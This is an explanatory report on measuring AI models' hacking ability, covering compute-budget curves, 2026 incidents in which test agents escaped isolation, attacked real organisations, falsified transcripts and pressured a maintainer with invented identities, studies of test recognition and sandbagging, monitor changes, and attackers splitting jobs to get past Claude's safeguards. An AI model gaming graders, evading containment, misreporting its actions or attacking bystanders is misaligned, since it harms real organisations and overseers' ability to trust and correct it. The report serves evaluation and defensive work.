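McFadyen and colleagues propose replacing a single score with a curve that shows a model's success rate at each level of inference compute. They also want testers to state how many attempts and what feedback the model had, and to compare models at equal budgets. The low end of the curve is relevant to an attacker with little money, and the high end to a government.

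Suppose two models both succeed on 30% of tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens. One reached 30% at 5 million tokens and hasn't improved since, while the other is still gaining 5 percentage points each time the budget doubles. They would look equal on a single score, but the second is more concerning if an attacker can spend more or prices fall.

Testers can draw the whole curve from one set of runs at the highest limit. They record when each run first succeeded, then count how many had succeeded by each earlier point. But METR points out that an agent may work differently if it expects to have a day rather than a week, so its progress after one day of a week-long run may understate what it would do with a one-day limit.

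Irregular also suggests plotting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The cost per success is high at very low budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker concerned about money would set the limit roughly where the cost per success is lowest.

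The computing costs of a basic curve are modest for a large developer. At $10 a run, five runs of each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Testing with safeguards on and off, and with two scaffolds, would quadruple that to about $14,200. Cyber ranges and the staff time needed to check the records for faults like those AISI found would add to the total. AISI also reports that the latest models reach still higher scores at budgets above 100 million tokens, so the cost of testing grows as models improve.

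AISI is working on ways to predict results at high token budgets from runs with smaller ones. Such predictions will be least reliable for long attacks. For example, a curve for The Last Ones that stopped at 10 million tokens would include no full takeovers to extrapolate from. AISI also hopes to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve new tasks. For its capture-the-flag tasks, that budget may be well above 50 million tokens, since all ten models were still improving at that point.

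## Can a test be trusted if the model cheats or recognises it?

A large token budget also gives a model more time to look for a way around the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents in the company's own hacking tests tried riskier and more clearly forbidden strategies as they put more effort into reasoning.

If a model cheats by taking a forbidden shortcut and nobody notices, its score will be too high. A result can also mislead because the model recognised the test and behaved differently than it would elsewhere, or because it failed on purpose (*sandbagging*), which makes the score too low. Testers have caught models cheating on hacking tests many times. There is also good evidence that models recognise tests, though most of it concerns how models behave rather than how well they hack. Most of the evidence for sandbagging comes from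 experiments designed to elicit it.

### Cheating on hacking tests

A hacking test asks a model to break into systems, so testers can't treat every break-in as cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that is outside a task's scope or against its rules, and that aims for a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. The definition doesn't require the model to intend any deception.

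AISI found that all five models it studied from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target (sometimes the one they were running on) and probed the test software for the answer. Another language model read the full record of each run and flagged suspicious actions. It may have missed some attempts, so AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds. More capable models didn't cheat more often, which suggests that cheating depends a lot on how developers train the models.

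When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating was also often missing from their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

AISI had misconfigured one of its tests, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, but AISI thinks it could have worked against less secure infrastructure.

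AISI staff manually read the records behind its published capability results, and as far as they know, no successful cheat has inflated a score. This is fairly reassuring about AISI's figures, but manual review is slow, and a benchmark that checks only the final answer doesn't have this protection.

Some cheating is itself evidence of hacking ability. A model that looks up a solution has shown only that it can search, but a model that breaks into the grading system has used a real hacking skill, possibly a harder one than the task required. Marking both runs as failures prevents cheating from inflating the score, but it also hides the break-in, which is the more worrying result.

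### How to count a cheat

The choice of counting rule can change a result enormously. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

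| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | n/a |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At the doubling time of 4.2 months that METR's software results imply, this gap equals more than a year and a half of progress.

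Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the tester leaves out the runs with cheating. The 30% may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the five honestly if there had been no shortcut. The 80% includes credit for work the model didn't do. The 60% is too high if the model cheats mainly when it's stuck. When METR left out the cheating runs, it also lost all its data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

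METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software work. The figures don't measure hacking, but AISI's hacking suite also has few long tasks and would probably be just as sensitive to a few disputed runs.

### Tests that reached real systems

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

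OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they got around both restrictions. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI, these agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents expected a scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not raise their scores.

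OpenAI later reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took limited internal data and four private code repositories. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

An internal team had already noticed disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised them that they didn't need to stop the run.

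OpenAI attributes the incident partly to training that may have rewarded complicated cheating and to the models' persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. The tests also ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold or more when it had ChatGPT's usual scaffold and standing instructions. The incident is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary ChatGPT users would see.

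Most troubling for anyone who relies on test results, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the cases they spotted were small, obvious trials of the technique, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. AISI also checks for cheating by reading transcripts. Wijk's team had so much material that they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them about an incident it had taken part in.

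OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, the newer Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

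AISI had its own incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so it hadn't escaped from the test system.

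The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

At all three organisations, at least one incident involved a task that the model couldn't complete in the intended way, or believed it couldn't. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the model to think that every solution broke the rules. This doesn't explain all the rule-breaking, since Mythos 5 also broke the rules in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Still, checking that tasks are solvable is an easy precaution. Testers can't do this for zero-day searches, so those tests need to give the model an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely.

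### Did the models know what was real?

Anthropic first said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It has since withdrawn that explanation as too strong, because it relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It now judges that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

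Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They returned to the point in the worst run just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They then edited the summary the model was working from, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a fully simulated environment. With about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

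Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause real harm. A tester who only asks a model what it would do may therefore get the right answers from a model that does the opposite.

Good behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model, didn't attack, but its reasoning more often included the possibility that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

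AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training, which supports the first explanation. But a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could get the same result. Settling the question would take tests that models can't recognise, or good records of what they do in ordinary use.

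Recognition is less of a problem for capability scores. If the goal is to capture a flag, a model has the same reason to try whether the company is real or fictional. It might even do better if it knows it's in an exercise, because most exercises have a solution and no defenders to hide from. But this knowledge can also lead to wasted effort. Most of the ExploitGym agents already had the right answer and kept attacking to satisfy a check that didn't exist. So completing a cyber range is still good evidence that a model can carry out the attack, but a model that leaves bystanders alone in a test may not do so elsewhere.

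A model that recognises a test could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues let models read that a high arithmetic score would lead developers to remove that skill, and several then did worse. These experiments show that sandbagging is possible, but they don't show that it has lowered any published hacking score. In the 2026 incidents, the models instead went to extreme lengths to pass.

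### Isolation and realism

Real attackers can download tools and look up known flaws, so a test without internet access may make a model look weaker than it would be in a real attack. AISI allowed internet access in July for this reason, but not in the later Zero Energy runs. Besides being safer, isolation improves accuracy in one way, by preventing the model from looking up the answers.

Making a test more realistic also makes it harder for a model to tell when it has left the test. Anthropic points out that practice networks often contain realistic details, so such details aren't clear evidence that a target is real. A crude simulation avoids this confusion, but models recognise it as a test more easily.

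Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models got out through a service it provided for installing software. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that AI labs could no longer guarantee agents would stay inside their test environments.

Clearer instructions would help in some cases. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. But the agents in ExploitGym had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and they put enormous effort into getting around that restriction.

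AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all changed how they test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI now requires a justification for it, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic has set security requirements for its testing partners. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, so they now include a hacking task with no permitted solution. OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its tests, and monitors the chain of thought in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above. After the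 most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Live monitoring may let testers make tests more realistic by allowing limited internet access and stepping in if a model misuses it. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing finished runs would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably. However, if a monitor stops a run halfway, testers learn that the model tried something forbidden but not whether the attack would have succeeded.

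## Do test results carry over to real, defended targets?

Even when a model completes a test without cheating, the result only shows what it can do to the test network. A company's own network differs from the test network in ways that can make the score overstate or understate what the model could do there. Attacks on real victims could provide a check, but most victims never publish what happened, and much of what outsiders know about AI's part in attacks comes from companies that sell AI or security.

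### What ranges leave out

Ranges vary, but most lack the things in this table.

| Missing from most ranges | Why it matters | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders who respond | Nobody changes passwords or disconnects machines during the attack | Too high |
| Alarms with consequences | The agent can fail repeatedly and noisily at no cost | Too high |
| Everyday noise | The agent has fewer irrelevant files and machines to sort through, though also no normal activity to hide in | Mostly too high |
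| Large, untidy layouts | The network has fewer dead ends, but also fewer forgotten machines and old passwords | Either |
| Staff to deceive | The agent can't trick anyone into giving it access | Too low |
| A choice of victims | A criminal can give up on one company and try an easier one | Too low |

The lack of defenders probably matters most, and its effect depends on how long the attack takes. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of detecting and removing an intruder. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, has a 45% chance of finishing before that happens (0.95^15.4). One that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, has an 11% chance. Both models succeeded in every run they completed on the range, but against this team the faster one would succeed about four times as often. A faster agent may also be noisier and so easier to detect, which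 a range without defenders can't show.

A test range with no defenders is fairly realistic for a small firm with no security team, so an AI's score there is a better guide to how it would perform against such a firm than against a bank.

*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) makes a similar point about Booz Allen's benchmark, which ranked 18 models. Sanabria writes that most companies that attackers compromise run Microsoft systems with few internal barriers, so a simple Windows range resembles the networks of many likely victims. In the benchmark's second round, published less than a week after the first, Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra took over the network reliably, and three other models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, did so occasionally. But Sanabria notes that Booz Allen didn't publish the cost of the runs, and he assumes that the range had no security controls or active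 defenders, though the description of the method left this unclear.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign of attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

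The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside their own framework. They entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate on its own. They told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploits. An operator had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to steal. In one example, Claude's part took one to four hours and the operator's took two to ten minutes.

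Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but that figure appears to leave out the work of building the attack framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building it was the hardest part and needed a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. If the framework took 60 days to build, and Claude did 85 of the 100 days' work in each round of attacks, its share of the total would be 53% after one round (85 of 160 days) and 80% after ten (850 of 1,060). The AI's share is therefore much closer to Anthropic's estimate when a group attacks many targets, or gets its framework from someone else, than when it builds a framework for a single campaign.

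Claude also made mistakes that mattered more than they would on a range, where a false claim just earns no points. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators so had to check every result themselves, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, soon criticised Anthropic's account for including no *indicators of compromise*, which are traces such as network addresses and files that let others recognise the same attacker. He added that the techniques were standard and that existing products could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without public indicators, other organisations couldn't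 check whether the group had attacked them too.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually sped up and how often people had to step in. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports harsher reactions. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt, and Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get more out of the models than everyone else. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch it, and suggested that the group may have wanted the publicity.

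These objections weaken the claim that the campaign was new and highly autonomous more than the claim that it took place. MITRE has added the campaign to its catalogue, but the entry follows Anthropic's account and so isn't independent confirmation. Later test results have largely resolved Tentler's doubt about what models can do, but they can't show how much of this campaign depended on people, which was Easterly's question.

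### How attackers used Claude in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and this time includes indicators of compromise for several groups. By then, lone individuals and criminals were working much like the 2025 campaign. Several used public frameworks such as PentAGI, or adaptations of them, so attackers could now download the part that Klein had called the hardest.

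| Attacker | Use of AI | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Built and ran tools for most of each operation | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Searched for exposed passwords and keys, then explored victims' systems | Full control of one victim's cloud systems about three hours after starting with a single stolen login token |
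| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Searched for new flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted, and over a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Directed a team of agents that ran on stolen accounts | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Repeated one successful attack with small changes | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |

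The Russian-speaking espionage group's agents checked whether security products were detecting its malware. If one was, they altered and rebuilt the malware until it got through, and only then prepared it for use. GPT-6 Astra's middling result on Irregular's evasion tasks may therefore understate the danger from a patient attacker, who can test and revise malware in private as often as necessary. Such preparation helps much less against an analyst who notices unusual activity, such as an accountant's login downloading engineering files at 3 a.m.

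Defenders may have little time to respond, as the three-hour takeover shows. If they had a 5% chance per hour of stopping an intruder, as in the earlier example, an attack this fast would finish 86% of the time.

Anthropic says none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. But some involved new software flaws. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, against at least four victims. The Chinese-speaking group found several flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. Breaking into a website through a flaw in its software is a familiar method, but installing updates promptly doesn't stop it if the flaw is a zero-day, meaning one that has no fix yet.

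People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Autonomy let one person handle dozens of victims at once, but more autonomy didn't reliably mean more harm, since a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

These attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable or Mythos models. So the cases confirm that hacking ability carries over to real victims, but they involve weaker models than the ones with the best test results. They can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could do to a well-defended company what it did to Zero Energy.

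### AI in other attacks

Malware can also call a language model while it runs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* credits Google's Threat Intelligence Group with discovering *LAMEHUG*, which uses a model to write new code during an attack. A defender who takes apart a captured copy therefore won't find the code that the model will write later. But the malware has to contact the model from inside the victim's network, which defenders can look for, and if a company hosts the model, that company can cut off access.

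The rise in AI-assisted attacks that NCSC has seen since September 2026 comes from more ordinary tools. According to Martin, organisations in several sectors have reported attacks using agent frameworks designed for *red teaming*, in which a company hires people to attack it and find its weaknesses. Attackers run these frameworks on cheap open-weight models or on models they access through illegal resellers. Artex is currently the most common framework. Press reports link it to the compromise of the European Commission in October 2026, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it.

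NCSC found that the frameworks exploit no new weaknesses and give the agents no tools that a typical attacker lacks. The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. A forgotten password or an unprotected service that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. The frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. NCSC believes ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

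This is a weaker kind of attack than the one on Zero Energy, where the models did original research to get past well-maintained systems, and it takes much less skill. A model that scores low on a hard range may still be able to break into an organisation that has left a working password in a public file.

Attackers can also exploit AI that the victim uses. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea's TraderTraitor, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of its own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that hijacking the tool was the only new step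 and that the others needed no AI. If he is right, the largest theft in this record provides almost no evidence about the offensive ability of models. A hacking test wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the weakness lay in what a trusted tool could do once someone else controlled it.

### Many more known flaws

Software makers and researchers recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

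AI has made flaws much easier to find, yet attackers still use very few of them. That share is often taken as a sign of restraint, and in one sense it is, but if the share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of the under 50,000 recorded in 2025. This is a rough calculation, because attackers may not yet have used flaws that came to light in October.

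The number of attacks can also differ widely from the number of exploited flaws, because a single flaw may affect one victim or, in a popular product, lead to thousands of break-ins. Officials could therefore be right that the surge in discoveries hadn't brought a matching rise in exploitation by early November, even if attackers were exploiting more distinct flaws.

The NCSC's incident figures don't show whether test results carry over to real, defended targets, because they cover a year that ended just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks began. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, writes that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. These figures make a useful baseline for next year.

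### Why haven't attacks risen as fast as test scores?

One explanation is that attackers don't need better AI. A criminal who can log in with a stolen password, for example, doesn't need a model that writes browser exploits. Sanabria argues that flaws several years old still give criminals plenty of ways in, and that people who attack for money won't do extra work unless they have to. NCSC's figures support him. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: through a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, a valid account the attacker had obtained, or a remote access service.

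This explains quite well why AI-made zero-days are scarce, but not why attackers would avoid using AI to speed up familiar techniques. The 2026 cases show that many use it this way.

Another explanation is that attackers are slow to adopt new methods. A study of criminals' online discussions from January to July 2025, by Dupont and co-authors, found them generally sceptical that AI was useful for attacks. Models have improved a great deal since then. The order of events also fits slow adoption. A state-backed group used an agent framework in September 2025, lone hacktivists and criminals were doing so by the spring and summer of 2026, and NCSC noticed a wider rise from September. If adoption is the main limit, attacks should keep increasing for some time even if nobody releases a better model. Cost may be part of the delay, as Sanabria suggests, but the median cost of a full takeover of Zero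 Energy was $168, so computing costs alone are probably not holding criminals back.

Attackers may also be using AI widely without anyone noticing. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. Even when investigators examine an attack, they may find nothing to show whether a person or a model typed the commands. These gaps could easily explain why few attacks are labelled "AI", but they explain much less well why the total number of attacks has not soared, because a hospital whose records have been encrypted knows it was attacked, whatever the attacker used. Espionage is the exception, since the victim may never discover the theft. When Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, two of the organisations had noticed nothing.

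Slow adoption probably explains most of the gap between test scores and attacks, and new attacks look so much like old ones because attackers don't need zero-days. Hidden use is likely to matter most for spies. The three explanations have different implications for defenders. If attackers don't need better AI, closing the old weaknesses will eventually force some of them to use it. If adoption is slow, defenders have a limited time to prepare while the present calm lasts.

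### Who ends up in the incident reports

Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. These cases therefore overstate how inventive the average attacker is. They may also understate how careful the best attackers are, because Anthropic can describe only the people it caught.

Suppose 1,000 groups use a company's model for attacks, 800 of them careless and 200 careful. If the company catches 20% of the careless groups and 2% of the careful ones, it will find 160 careless groups and 4 careful ones. Careful groups make up 20% of the attackers but only 2.4% of those in the company's records. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. Anthropic based another analysis on 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and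 technical skill no longer does. Its automated safeguards and investigators had picked out those accounts, so the result partly reflects what they could detect.

Each source of evidence has a different blind spot:

- **AI companies' records** show exactly what an attacker asked a model to do. But each company sees only its own models, and an attacker can divide the work among several.
- **Investigations of victims' systems** show what happened, but often not who or what chose each step. The victim or its security firm usually keeps the findings private.
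- **Criminal forums** reveal prices and fashions. Buyers there exaggerate, sellers cheat them, and the most capable groups stay away.
- **Public attack tools** can be studied by anyone, but they set only a minimum for what well-funded attackers have.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that AI cyberattacks will become harder to observe, especially those by the most capable attackers. AI companies' records are the most detailed source, but attackers may disappear from them by switching from closed to open-weight models. They might switch because open-weight models become as good value, because safeguards on closed models become too strict, or because most attacks turn out not to need the best models. NCSC's description of frameworks running on open models suggests that this switch has begun. If it continues, AI companies could report fewer attacks in a year when the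 true number has risen.

Better forensic methods would help, and so would honeypots that attract AI agents and record how they behave. Honeypots don't rely on a victim coming forward or on the attacker choosing a particular company's model, though they would still mostly catch careless attackers.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

NCSC officials have argued both sides of whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, expects it to help attackers more, at least in the short term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his argument, which starts with the feedback each side gets. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an attacker's agent can keep trying until it succeeds. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success. For example, an agent that tightens a firewall can't easily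 tell whether the change has prevented an attack.

Mistakes also tend to do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may waste only tokens, whereas a defender works on systems that people are using. A faulty update can cut off every employee who works from home, causing roughly the disruption the attacker intended. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which they can't do at machine speed. Chismon advises organisations to start by using AI for low-risk tasks, such as summarising intelligence for analysts, and not to wait for autonomous defence to protect them.

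His argument is strongest for changes to live systems. It applies much less to finding flaws, where defenders get the same clear feedback as attackers and can work on a copy. Martin describes Project DROMOS, a UK government trial of frontier AI that was meant to last four weeks. Officials extended it to live government systems, where it found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. Defenders can also start with the source code, the network plans and permission to look, none of which an intruder has.

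NCSC's annual review relies on this when it states that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The review adds that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment, so it doesn't really contradict Chismon, who is talking about what defenders can do now.

A discovery helps defenders only once they install the fix, and publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look. If a company takes 30 days to install an update and attackers need 20 days to work out an exploit from it, the attackers have 10 days to use it. If AI cuts their work to one day, they have 29, and the company would have to install updates within 11 days to be as safe as before. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, the NCSC expects many more such races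 between attackers and defenders. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that in October 2026, governments and companies rushed to install updates after researchers with AI help found two critical flaws in a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites. Organisations that updated quickly ended up safer than before, but the rest were in more danger than if nobody had found the flaws. Even for quick organisations, a backlog of reported but unfixed flaws can delay the benefit.

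In a 2025 study of the offence–defence balance, Lohn collected nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI would affect each. He concluded that no single answer applies everywhere. A national average would hide differences between defenders. A software company that can test its code with the best models and update every customer overnight may well gain from AI. A water utility with twenty-year-old control equipment that it can't easily update or switch off will probably lose, at least until it replaces the equipment.

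### NCSC's outlook to 2028

In its 2026 review, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" (80 to 90% on the intelligence analysts' scale) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028. It gave the same rating to China, Russia and other states routinely using AI in cyber operations by then, and named China as the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure.

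In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change what attackers want, but highly likely that it will increase their speed, scale and efficiency. It also expects attackers to use AI more to expand existing techniques than to find new flaws. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a judgement that attackers will "likely" (55 to 75%) use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure.

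This agrees with the attacks seen so far but fits the laboratory results less well. The Chinese-speaking group's possible zero-days and the original research on Zero Energy suggest that new flaws could become a normal part of attacks sooner than the review implies. But attackers will have little reason to pay for new flaws while old ones still work, and infrastructure operators replace equipment slowly.

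The ransomware forecast sets a low bar, since a single attack would fulfil it. Attackers already target infrastructure without any known help from AI. The UK and the EU blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. By 2028, the harder question may be whether the malware in such an attack was "AI-powered", particularly if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

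## How do developers decide on release when they cannot rule a capability out?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can count the attacks it leads to. The largest developers have written rules that tie this decision to what a model can do. OpenAI long relied on its models being too weak to trigger its strictest rules. In August 2026, it announced that it could no longer be sure of this for GPT-6 Astra, and it released the model 27 days later.

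### How a capability threshold works

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger protection. The developer promises not to release a model that reaches the threshold, or sometimes not to keep developing it, until certain safeguards are in place. Making the promise early is useful because the developer doesn't yet have a finished product it wants to sell.

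OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking capability, High and Critical. Models first take automated tests, and OpenAI has chosen scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework is meant for harms that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

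Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has none. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer requires |
|---|---|---|
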